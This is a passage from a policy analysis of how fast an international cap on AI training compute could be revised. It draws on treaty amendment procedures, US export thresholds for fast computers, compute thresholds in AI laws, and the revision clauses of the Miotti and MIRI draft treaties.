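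Under the convention, an executive council of 41 states examines such a proposal. If the council recommends adoption and no party objects within 90 days, the change counts as approved. If any party objects, the proposal goes to the full conference of parties, which normally meets once a year. An approved change binds every party 180 days after notification.

The council recommended the proposal in January 2019, and it could have taken effect by about October if nobody had objected. Russia, which had made a competing proposal, objected. The conference adopted both proposals in November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020. They were the first changes to the schedules since the convention entered into force in 1997. The objection delayed the change by about eight months, equivalent to 0.5 orders of magnitude of safety margin. The changes took effect 20 months after the first proposal and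 27 months after the attack.

This is the only fast procedure in the table that belongs to a weapons treaty, but it is an imperfect precedent for lowering a compute cap. The convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the schedules listed it. The change extended declarations and inspections to chemicals that no state admitted to making, so no government had to give up anything it openly possessed. Lowering a compute cap, by contrast, would forbid training runs that companies had been doing legally.

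### Tacit acceptance

Under some treaties, a change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, switched to this rule after its older method failed. Its 1960 convention on safety at sea required two-thirds of the parties to accept each amendment. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none ever entered into force.

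The replacement convention of 1974 introduced tacit acceptance for its technical chapters. The IMO circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before a committee considers it, and two-thirds of the parties present and voting must adopt it. Governments then have a fixed period of at least one year to object. The amendment fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months after the period ends, except for states that objected.

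Going from adoption to entry into force therefore takes at least eighteen months, and the parties know the date in advance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the IMO decided in November to strengthen security on ships and in ports. A conference adopted new rules in December 2002, and they took effect on 1 July 2004. This was almost the shortest timetable the convention allowed, but the full response still took 34 months from the attacks. At 6x a year, a delay that long would use up 2.2 orders of magnitude of the safety margin.

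The International Health Regulations, which govern how states report and respond to disease outbreaks, work in a similar way. Governments submitted more than 300 proposed changes by September 2022 and adopted a package on 1 June 2024. Most states then had ten months from notification to reject it, and it entered into force for them twelve months after notification, on 19 September 2025. The wait had been 24 months. Governments agreed in May 2022 to halve it, but the old rule applied to that change too, so the shorter wait did not take effect until May 2024. If parties to a compute cap found their revision procedure too slow, they might have to go through it once more to replace it.

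Tacit acceptance overcomes the kind of inertia that has delayed the IAEA's move to two-year budgets, because a government that does nothing is counted as accepting. It is much weaker against a government determined to refuse. The United States rejected the new health regulations in July 2025, two months before they took effect, so they do not bind it. If the United States or China could opt out of a lower compute cap in the same way, the other would have little reason to obey it.

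Under the IMO's tonnage rule, objections from states with larger merchant fleets count for more. A compute treaty could similarly weight objections by the number of AI chips each state holds. A lower cap would then never take effect against the will of the states that could most easily ignore it, but those states would also have a veto.

### Agreements between two parties

A change to a treaty between two states does not have to wait for approval from many parliaments. Scher and colleagues rely on this advantage when they argue for limiting how many states must consent to changes in their proposed agreement. The history of arms control between Washington and Moscow only partly supports their argument.

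Like the MIRI draft, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty sets a numerical cap. It forbids underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it on 3 July 1974, and it entered into force more than 16 years later, on 11 December 1990.

Much of the delay came from a dispute about measurement. Each side estimated the other's yields from seismic waves, but an explosion of the same size produces stronger waves in the hard rock of the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than at the American site in Nevada. American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, but many seismologists thought they had misread the signals. In 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. A new protocol in 1990 provided for such measurements at larger tests, and the US Senate then approved the treaty unanimously.

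Both governments had said in 1976 that they would respect the limit in the meantime. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the estimated yields of Soviet tests were consistent with a 150-kiloton ceiling. If Soviet tests did stay under that ceiling, the cap was effective about 21 months after signature, although it was not legally binding for another fourteen years. The parties to a compute cap could make a similar promise and avoid most of such a delay. But they would be relying on that promise when disputes over measurement were most likely to lead one of them to break it.

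The same summit produced a quicker change. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had allowed each country two sites for missiles that shoot down incoming warheads. On the day they signed the test ban, Nixon and Brezhnev also signed a protocol that cut the number to one. It entered into force 23 months later, in May 1976. This is the closest case in the table to two rivals lowering a cap they had already agreed, but neither country had built a second site, so each gave up a right it was not using.

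Two-party treaties have entered into force faster still. The original Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did so just over four months after signature. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles and introduced intrusive inspections, took less than six months. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev were both committed to it and wanted it in force for their Moscow summit. However, the talks had begun in 1981 and had broken down for more than a year.

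The 1979 SALT II treaty never entered into force. Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, which was unrelated to the treaty's numerical limits. A two-party treaty needs both countries, so a crisis or an election in either one can stop it. Six months is therefore not a safe allowance for ratification, even though the successful treaties alone would suggest it is.

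The two countries also had no quick procedure for changing their most important limits. New START, their 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, let a joint commission change technical details of its protocol without ratification, but only if the changes did not affect either side's substantive rights. Changing the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would have required a full amendment. In 2021 the two governments extended the treaty by five years within about two weeks of Joe Biden taking office. They could act that quickly because the treaty already provided for an extension and the limits stayed the same.

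### Studies of flexibility clauses

For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos compared the provisions of 234 agreements with the problems they addressed. The agreements were a random sample from the UN's treaty collection and covered economics, the environment, human rights and security. States that were more uncertain about an agreement's future consequences were more likely to build in flexibility, by limiting its duration or including an escape clause, which lets a party suspend its obligations for a time.

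*The Politics of Trade Agreement Design* (2015), by Leonardo Baccini, Andreas Dür and Manfred Elsig, covered several hundred trade agreements and found that those requiring more of their members also tended to contain more flexibility. Governments seem willing to promise more when they know they can get out of the promise in hard times.

Given these findings, the parties to a compute cap would probably want some flexibility, because they would face great uncertainty. But escape clauses and expiry dates mostly help states loosen their obligations, and a cap has to get tighter to keep working. If it expired, developers could train models of any size. The studies also counted clauses without measuring how long states took to use them, so they give no figure for the response time.

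### Whether fast procedures would stay fast

Koremenos's work is based on the idea that states design a treaty to suit the problem, which makes the speeds in the table hard to interpret. States may grant a fast procedure only where a change will burden them little or where substitutes exist. If so, the procedure might be fast because of the subjects it handles, and it would be slower for a strategic technology.

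Several of the cases fit this explanation. Companies could replace HCFCs with other chemicals and had years to switch. No state admitted to having the chemicals that were added to the chemical weapons list. Shipping rules raise costs for competing fleets at the same time, and ports can turn away ships that fail to comply. By contrast, a laboratory under a lower compute cap could build an equally capable model only by using better algorithms, and better algorithms are what made the lower cap necessary.

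Low stakes cannot fully explain the delays, though. The IAEA's amendment on two-year budgets threatens nobody, yet it has been pending since 1999 because two-thirds of the members must formally accept it. The Montreal Protocol also suggests that procedure matters, since the same governments, at the same meetings, made changes faster by adjustment than by amendment. That comparison is imperfect, because the amendments covered new substances, while the adjustments only tightened limits on substances already covered.

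Even a fast procedure can stall when the stakes rise, as happened recently at the IMO. In April 2025 governments approved a draft charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions by 63 votes to 16. They planned to adopt it in October, and it would then enter into force in 2027 by tacit acceptance. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. In October governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Tacit acceptance begins only after adoption, so it could not prevent this delay.

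None of these treaties limits how long a major power may take to agree, so the fixed periods in their procedures are a more dependable guide for a compute cap than the time governments spent agreeing. Notice, objection and waiting periods total six to eighteen months in most of the fast cases, and negotiators could write shorter ones into a new treaty.

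## How often computing thresholds in law have been revised

Governments have repeatedly had to revise numerical limits on computing. From the early 1990s, the United States restricted exports of computers above a certain speed, and faster computers repeatedly made the limit obsolete. The US government could change the limit without a treaty, so this history shows how long a decision can take when no ratification is needed. Recent AI laws also contain compute thresholds, which their drafters knew would become outdated.

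### Export limits on fast computers

American companies needed a licence to export fast computers to many countries, because buyers could use them to design weapons or simulate nuclear tests. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This is a rate, whereas a training cap limits the total number of operations, but technical progress makes both kinds of limit outdated.

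*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gives the 1992 threshold as 195 MTOPS. It rose to 1,500 in 1994. In January 1996 officials sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Companies could sell freely to the first tier, which included western Europe, and hardly at all to the fourth, which included Iran and North Korea. Most of the argument was over the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

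The table shows the third tier's threshold for civilian buyers from 1996 (military buyers had a lower threshold until 2000). The last column shows how much faster chips would have become if their speed had doubled every eighteen months, a common rule of thumb at the time.

| Announced | Threshold (MTOPS) | Months since previous change | Rise in threshold | Growth in chip speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
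| February 1994 | 1,500 | – | 7.7x | – |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 23 | 4.7x | 2.4x |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 42 | 1.8x | 5.0x |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 7 | 1.6x | 1.3x |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 7 | 1.4x | 1.3x |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 4 | 3.0x | 1.2x |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 12 | 2.2x | 1.6x |
| February 2006 | New unit | 49 | – | 6.6x |

The seven intervals average 21 months, and their median is 12. Between 1994 and 2002 the threshold rose 127-fold, while chips improving at the assumed rate would have become only 39 times as fast. Officials were therefore relaxing the controls as well as keeping up with technology, but they raised the threshold in bursts and fell well behind chip speeds in the three and a half years before July 1999.

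Chip performance that doubles every eighteen months grows 1.6x a year, so it took about five years to gain an order of magnitude. Algorithmic progress of 6x a year gains as much in 1.3 years. A compute cap would therefore become outdated almost four times as fast as the export thresholds did, and the parties would have to revise it about every five months to keep it as current as those thresholds were. In gaps of 42 and 49 months between revisions, the cap would lose 2.7 and 3.2 orders of magnitude of its margin.

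Officials also fell behind on computer clusters, which their thresholds did not cover. Engineers had learned to link many cheap computers so that they worked as one fast machine, and no single part needed a licence. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), cites a committee that advised the Commerce Department. The committee reported in May 1999 that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the civilian threshold was 7,000. The government took another twenty months to announce a threshold above 70,000.

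### The waiting period and the missing analysis

Congress slowed the process in November 1997 with a law that required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If one of several departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. To raise the notification level, the President had to send Congress a justification and then wait 180 days. In October 2000, Congress shortened the wait to 60 days, the period that now appears in the U.S. Code's *Export Approvals for High Performance Computers*. At growth of 6x a year, a 180-day wait uses 0.38 orders of magnitude of a cap's margin, and a 60-day wait uses 0.13.

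The President could change the licence threshold at once, but departments could still use the old notification level to stop a sale until the waiting period ended. While that period was 180 days, officials tended to announce a new rise as soon as the previous one had taken full effect. They announced one on 1 February 2000, when the wait for the July 1999 change ended, and another on 30 August, sixteen days after the February change took effect. According to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002), the 28,000 MTOPS level announced in August took effect on 28 February 2001, and a level of 85,000 replaced it less than three weeks later, on 20 March.

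The law also required each justification from the President to cover whether other countries already sold such computers, what military uses the computers might have, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO repeatedly found that the President's reports dealt mainly with the first question and neglected the other two. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found the same problem in the justification for the January 2001 increase.

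GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) traced the next increase to a letter that an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, sent in August 2001. The new threshold took effect about seven months later, in March 2002. In his report to Congress, the President had named ten companies and predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002. In May 2002, only one of the ten, Unisys, was making such a server. Officials had relied on what the industry told them and had not studied foreign supply themselves.

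GAO criticised the government's approach again in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). According to the report, the Defense Department argued that nobody could analyse every military use while computers were changing so quickly, and its officials said that assessing the effects on national security would take a great deal of time and money. If so, the government achieved some of its shortest intervals between revisions by leaving out the slowest part of the work. The parties to a compute cap could not safely do the same, because they would need that analysis to decide how far to lower the cap.

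### Changing the unit of measurement

Replacing MTOPS took much longer than raising the threshold. In 1995, a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. GAO made the same criticism in December 2000 and recommended a panel of experts to find a better measure. The two departments saw no need for a panel because they were already reviewing similar questions. Commerce convened a panel in 2004.

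The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes two flaws in MTOPS. The metric counted simple operations that cheap processors had become very good at, so it could overstate their scientific usefulness by up to a factor of two. It also did not distinguish collections of these processors from vector computers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were more valuable for military work.

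The new measure counted only high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, and multiplied the result by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The threshold was 0.75 on this scale, which a vector computer would reach at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and any other computer at 2.5 trillion. The change also relaxed the controls. GAO found that 28 of the 29 computers licensed under special conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence.

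The United States proposed the new threshold in April 2005 to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls. The group agreed in December, and the American rule took effect in April 2006, a year after the proposal and more than five years after GAO recommended the panel. Progress of 6x a year would use up 4.2 orders of magnitude of safety margin over the longer period.

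A compute cap could face the same difficulty if gains from longer running time made training compute the wrong thing to limit. The parties would then have to agree on what a new unit should count before they could agree on a figure.

Bringing a threshold agreed abroad into American law could also be slow. The President reported to Congress within two months of the 2005 agreement, but Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* shows that the report on the increase the group agreed in December 2009 took fourteen months. That delay alone would use up 0.9 orders of magnitude of the safety margin.

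One of the bureau's procedures applied only to computers above 500 MTOPS. The bureau also admitted that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" this figure while they raised the main threshold several times. If an agreement set separate limits for new training, further training and monitoring, someone would have to check all of them at each revision.

### Thresholds in AI law

The first compute threshold for AI appeared in President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. Developers had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, describes how this and later laws allow for change. The order's figures were provisional, and it required the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions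 regularly.

Nobody updated the 10^26 figure. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024, more than ten months after the order, and kept the same number for training runs. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The threshold had lasted almost fifteen months, long enough for progress of 6x a year to reduce a safety margin by nearly one order of magnitude.

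| Rule | Threshold | Who can change it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 | Secretary of Commerce | Unchanged until revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, June 2024 | 10^25 | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Still 10^25 in April 2026 |
| US diffusion rule, January 2025 | 10^26, or the strongest open model | Nobody needs to, since it moves by itself | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
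| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 | State legislature, after yearly advice | First advice due by January 2027 |

In the European Union, the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Those three to six months would use 0.2 to 0.4 orders of magnitude of the safety margin, on top of the time the Commission takes to prepare the change.

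In April 2026, almost 22 months after the Act's adoption, Ansari still described the threshold as static. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell sixfold each year, a developer could by then have matched a June 2024 model trained with 10^25 FLOP using one twenty-sixth of the compute, or about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is far below the Act's threshold.

The American diffusion rule of January 2025 was designed to avoid repeated revisions. It restricted exports of unpublished model weights (a model's parameters) if training had used at least 10^26 operations. But it exempted any model weaker than the strongest one with public weights, because restricting a model would achieve little when anyone could download a better one. As open models improved, the effective threshold would have risen without officials having to revise the rule. The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025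 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply, so nobody learned how well the mechanism worked. Officials would have needed a way to decide which model was strongest, and developers would have had reason to dispute the decision.

California's SB 53 requires developers of models above 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. If legislators acted on the first recommendation during 2027, the new threshold would normally take effect in January 2028. A discovery made just after one recommendation would not be covered until the next, so two years could pass before the law reflected it. At 6x a year, a two-year delay amounts to 1.6 orders of magnitude. An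 earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have let a state body change the threshold without the legislature, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

These laws are too recent to show that their revision procedures have failed. The average interval between changes to the export thresholds was 21 months, and only the EU's threshold had definitely lasted that long. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that Congress could speed up the American process by letting an agency put a new threshold into force before inviting comments. They also suggest that Congress could set a fixed interval for reviews, since a survey found that federal agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when the law set a clear interval.

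### Hooker's criticism of fixed thresholds

In July 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker criticised these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. She also argued that a threshold fixed in law would soon cover the wrong models, because small recent models were outperforming much larger old ones. She thought governments that still wanted a threshold should keep adjusting it to the models being released and combine it with other measures of risk.

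Pistillo and colleagues concede much of this but defend thresholds as a first filter, since testing every model's abilities thoroughly would be expensive and hard to standardise. A model above the threshold gets a closer examination, which can show that it is harmless. The AI Act also partly covers models that the threshold wrongly misses, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP that it finds to have equivalent capabilities or impact.

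This is a good defence of a threshold for reporting and testing. It is a weaker defence of a cap, because a cap determines whether a run may go ahead, and an official who designates a dangerous model afterwards cannot undo its training. Inspectors who examine runs below the cap might stop some dangerous ones, but only if they recognise the danger before training ends. Hooker's objection therefore matters more for a cap than for the laws she was criticising. The other half of the defence is that an agency can update the number. This works only if the agency does so in time, and there is not yet an example of that under the AI laws.

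### Raising a limit and lowering one

Every numerical change in the export table raised the limit. According to the Commerce Department's 2002 chapter on these controls, an effective threshold should sit just above what risky buyers could obtain elsewhere. Officials therefore stopped trying to control ordinary computers as they became faster. A compute cap, by contrast, has to move down, towards smaller runs that more people can afford.

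Industry had good reason to ask for higher export thresholds, and its lobbying probably shortened the intervals. If officials proposed lowering a cap, the best-informed companies would instead gain by disputing the evidence. Companies would also need time to comply with a lower cap, whereas exporters could stop applying for licences as soon as a threshold rose. Because of these differences and the analysis that officials left out, the export record probably understates how long it would take to lower a cap.

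Taking back something a state already has can be even slower. In the 1990s Russia reportedly evaded American licensing rules to obtain 16 IBM computers, which it installed at a nuclear weapons laboratory. The United States demanded their return. After two years of negotiations, Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

The debate over AI thresholds shows some of the same upward pressure. The AI Act lists better algorithms as a reason to adjust its threshold, which should mean lowering it. But Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise it tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, and to review it periodically. Developers use more compute each year, so a fixed threshold covers more of them and gives regulators more work. Pistillo and colleagues count two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 by the time they wrote. Raising the threshold is a reasonable way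 to limit the burden of a reporting law, but raising a cap would remove protection while better algorithms were reducing the compute needed to build a dangerous model.

A compute cap might be revised faster than export thresholds were. Leaving an export threshold too low for another year risked no catastrophe, so officials had less reason to hurry than they would if a cap were failing. Congress had also designed the waiting period to restrain the President from loosening controls. The 1997 law let him add a country to the restricted list immediately but made him wait 120 days to remove one. An agreement on compute could likewise let reductions to its cap take effect immediately and delay increases.

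The United States has also tightened a computing threshold against the wishes of its own industry. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, using limits on processing speed and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded with chips that complied because their connections were slower. In October 2023 the government changed the criteria to cover those chips. The correction took a year, or 0.78 orders of magnitude at 6x a year, even though officials could identify the products that fell outside the rule and needed no other state's consent. They were also restricting what a rival could buy, whereas to lower a compute cap, the United States and China would each have to restrict what their own companies could train.

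## How draft agreements would revise a cap

The United States could correct its chip rules within a year because no other country had to agree. An international cap has no single government in charge, so a compute treaty has to specify who may lower the cap, who can block a change, and which limit applies during a dispute. Two draft agreements contain full legal text on these points. Neither has legal force, but they show what people who have worked on the problem think a revision would need.

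### A yearly conference

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, the figure MIRI also chose two years later. Developers of systems above 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they followed safety rules. Article III states that dangerous AI will take less compute as algorithms improve and as people find better ways to prompt finished models, so the parties would meet in Geneva to review the cap a year after the treaty took effect and at least once a year after that.

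Waiting for the next yearly conference could use as much as 0.78 orders of magnitude of the safety margin at growth of 6x a year, though the main nuclear treaty is reviewed only every five years. Miotti's draft has no voting rule or deadline for revising the cap. It also has no procedure for bringing a revised cap into force, although the original treaty could take effect 60 days after only two states had ratified it. If the parties disagreed, the old cap would presumably stay.

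Under Article VI, an international agency would eventually adjust the cap. An agency could act much faster than a conference, but this one would not exist when the treaty took effect. The parties would only promise to negotiate about it in good faith.

*Taking control* (2023), a related policy paper, proposes the same yearly meeting but suggests that the United States and the United Kingdom adopt national caps first. A government can lower a national cap without other countries' agreement, and Miotti's Article XI would preserve that freedom by letting each party set stricter limits at home. But if only one state lowered its cap, its rivals could go on training larger models.

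Miotti's draft may do more to shorten the compliance stage. Each state would have to write and regularly test a plan for stopping a training run quickly and for cutting off access to a dangerous model. A government that had rehearsed these steps could probably enforce a lower cap sooner.

### Ordinary changes under the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues divide the work between two bodies. The Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, monitors training and tests models. The Executive Council oversees the technical body. At first, its only members are the United States and China. The council can act only by consensus, so nothing changes if its members disagree. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

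It is unclear whether the technical body could lower the cap on its own authority. Under Article III it "proposes" changes to technical definitions, which suggests that the council must approve them. Under Article IV it "may modify" the training thresholds through the Article III process, and under Article XIV it may change definitions subject to the council's veto. That suggests a change stands unless vetoed. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft supports the second interpretation, since it describes the technical body as updating the thresholds as needed, with council members able to veto its decisions.

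A government determined to refuse can keep the old cap under either rule, so the difference matters most when a government is undecided. Suppose the technical body decides that the cap should fall to 10^23 FLOP, and one of the two governments takes a year to decide whether it agrees. If the change needs approval, the old cap applies for the whole year, because the draft sets no deadline for the council. If the change stands unless vetoed, the lower cap applies in the meantime, and a government that wants the old one back has to object openly.

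The veto interpretation has two problems. The draft does not state when an ordinary change takes effect or how long members have to veto it, so a government could reverse a reduction months after developers had adapted to it. Article III also gives the Director-General a special power to make urgent changes immediately, which would hardly be necessary if ordinary changes already took effect immediately.

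Article IV expressly lets the technical body modify the thresholds, but a government could also argue that lowering the cap requires an amendment, because the figure of 10^24 FLOP appears in Article II and Article XIV classes revisions to the articles as amendments. Article IV makes this argument weak, but a state looking for a reason to reject a lower cap might use it. Scher and colleagues think a final treaty might leave such numbers out of the main text, which would remove the basis for the argument.

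Even an amendment could be quick. The council would send its proposal to all parties with an explanation, but only council members would vote, and the amendment would take effect as soon as they agreed. The draft does not require each party to ratify an amendment, although a country's own constitution might. A review conference open to all parties would also meet every three years, but the cap could be revised without waiting for one.

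### The thirty-day emergency power

If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the training thresholds, the number of chips people may keep outside monitored facilities, and the boundaries of forbidden research. An emergency change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it, and either council member can refuse.

This is much faster than the quickest treaty procedures. The Director-General could respond almost at once to a sudden advance on the scale of the transformer.

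The power would help less when the evidence is open to dispute. The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach took ten weeks, so thirty days is probably too short for a new independent assessment, and the technical body would have to finish its assessment before the Director-General acted. The two governments might also know little about the tests behind the decision. Under Article XIII, the technical body may give them a summary of the results, and the Director-General may release details if doing so might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A government that had seen only a summary could easily justify refusing.

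Council members have a general veto over the technical body, but under the emergency clause changes remain in effect for thirty days, so lawyers could disagree about whether a veto in the first week would take effect. The draft also does not address whether the Director-General could reissue the same change on the thirty-first day. Repeated renewals would make the council's approval pointless, so its members would probably resist them.

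The clause does not restrict the Director-General to lowering the cap, so an official could in principle raise it for thirty days, for example by arguing that the coalition urgently needed a more capable model for defence. If the increase were a mistake, a dangerous model could be trained in that time and would still exist after the increase expired, whereas a mistaken reduction would only interrupt some training for a month. By the drafters' figures, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days. Limiting the emergency power to reductions would remove this risk with little downside.

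### When one council member refuses

Suppose tests show that the danger level has fallen tenfold, and on 1 March the Director-General lowers the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. If either the United States or China refuses to approve the reduction, it lapses on 31 March and the cap returns to 10^24 FLOP. Either country's refusal would also block an ordinary change or an amendment.

Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. The rule does this well, since neither country can raise the cap alone. But a deadlock loosens the cap in practice, because improving algorithms get more capability from the same compute. A government that prefers a looser cap can therefore get the same effect by waiting.

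The draft's training rules contain a partial remedy. Every run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either may withhold approval or demand changes, and the clause does not limit their reasons. If China blocked a lower cap, American inspectors could refuse to approve any new run above 10^23 FLOP, including runs in China. Chinese inspectors could do the same in the United States. Either country could therefore impose a lower cap on new declared runs without the other's consent, down to 10^22 FLOP. If the cap had to fall 6x a year, those two orders of magnitude would last 2.6 years.

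Refusing to approve training runs would be a crude way to revise a treaty. Inspectors approve runs before training starts, so those already approved could continue unless the technical body paused them, and a council member could veto the pause. The country whose runs were refused might retaliate by refusing all of the other's. It could also complain that the inspectors were abusing their position, but the council could not rule without both countries' agreement.

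An angry government might leave the agreement instead. The draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. A government leaving to train larger models would have a strong reason to refuse.

A long dispute between the two governments could also disable the emergency power. The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the governments must agree on a successor. There is no rule for filling the post if they don't.

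The drafters set short deadlines for responding to suspected violations. A state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The five-day limit is half what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, because digital developments can spread quickly. The same reasoning would justify a deadline for the council to vote on a lower cap, and a rule for what happens if it misses that deadline.

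| Way of changing the cap | Who decides | Vote | Speed | Result of a deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's yearly conference | All parties | Not stated | Up to a year's wait, then an unknown delay | Old cap presumably stays |
| Miotti's future agency | The agency | Not stated | Unknown until the parties create it | Not stated |
| MIRI emergency change | Director-General, then council | None for thirty days, then consensus | Immediate | Old cap returns after thirty days |
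| MIRI ordinary change, if it needs approval | Council | Consensus | No deadline | Old cap stays |
| MIRI ordinary change, if it stands unless vetoed | Technical body | Either council member can veto | No date stated | Old cap stays or returns |
| MIRI amendment | Council | Consensus | As soon as members agree | Old text stays |
| Refusal to approve runs under the MIRI draft | American or Chinese inspectors | Either country alone | Immediate, for new runs | New declared runs stop, down to 10^22 FLOP |

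### Fast powers or fixed rules

A small body that can act quickly lets states set a higher cap for the same level of safety. If it shortened the whole response from three years to one, the parties would need 1.6 orders of magnitude less margin at 6x a year, so the cap could be 36 times as high. Developers could then train many useful models that a slower agreement would have to forbid. Scher and colleagues give the technical body room to act quickly because AI changes fast.

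People who distrust such a body worry that it will make mistakes or be misused. Scher and colleagues themselves want the council to review changes carefully, because overzealous officials might impose misguided restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which concerns American policy rather than a treaty, Fist, Khan and colleagues warn against creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. If governments do have to slow AI down, Fist, Khan and colleagues would rather they specify in advance how much automation of AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and step in only after AI passes that point.

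Companies would have good reason to try to influence the technical body in MIRI's draft agreement, because it could exempt activities from the cap if the Director-General considered them safe. A company with an exemption could train models that its competitors could not. The agreement also has a problem with consent, because it is meant to bind nearly every country, but at first only two could vote on changes. The others could send recommendations, which the council would be free to ignore.

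The best defence of fast powers is that a wrong reduction does much less lasting damage than a late one. The council can let a mistaken reduction lapse after a month, but states may never get rid of a dangerous model. This is a strong argument for a power to lower the cap, but not for a power to raise it or grant exemptions. Critics can also reply that after one or two false alarms, the governments might choose a Director-General who would never use the power. The parties would then have a high cap whose safety depended on a fast response they could no longer expect.

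The alternative is a lower cap that seldom changes. Companies would know the rule years in advance and would have fewer decisions to lobby over. If the danger level is 10^26 FLOP today and falls by a factor of 6 each year, a cap meant to last five years would have to be about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Many harmless and useful models would be illegal for most of that time.

Such a cap would also be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could easily find a data centre with 1,000 chips, and expect that finding one with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult. Sixteen H100s can perform 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in under ten days. The parties would still need a way to lower the cap if they had underestimated progress. If progress were 16x a year, the five-year margin would last just over three years.

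Under a schedule of automatic reductions, the parties could agree at the start that the cap would fall sixfold each year unless they jointly decided otherwise. A deadlock would leave the reductions in place. The cap would often fall too slowly or too quickly. If progress were really 16x a year, the margin would still shrink by 0.43 orders of magnitude annually. If it were 2x, the cap would be three times tighter than necessary after one year and nine times after two. From 10^24 FLOP, the schedule would reach 10^22 in 2.6 years, and inspectors would then have to look for much smaller runs. But a government that found the reductions too severe would have to bring evidence and ask for relief, whereas under the MIRI draft it can prevent reductions by not acting.

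The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests another rule that adjusts itself. Companies could use a model for AI research only after a set time, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. Officials would not have to revise a number as models improved. This rule would slow progress without setting a ceiling, so it could not replace a cap.

A workable compromise would use a schedule for steady progress and an emergency power for sudden advances. Each emergency reduction would stay in force until both council members agreed to lift it. This would let an official backed by one government restrict the other's companies indefinitely, which Washington and Beijing might both refuse. But a government willing to sign the MIRI draft would give up little more, at least for reductions that left the cap above 10^22 FLOP, because the draft already lets each country's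 inspectors refuse the other's runs above that level.

### Research restrictions

Slower algorithmic progress reduces the safety margin used during every stage of a response, including a deadlock. If restrictions reduced progress from 6x to 2x a year, a three-year response would use 0.9 orders of magnitude of margin instead of 2.3.

MIRI's ban on research towards more capable general AI is the most direct attempt to do this. Article VIII divides restricted research into prohibited research, which states must prevent, and controlled research, which may continue if the technical body can monitor it. The restrictions also cover methods for training across scattered chips and the design of more efficient chips, both of which would make secret runs easier. To check compliance, the technical body could arrange interviews with researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk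 organisations.

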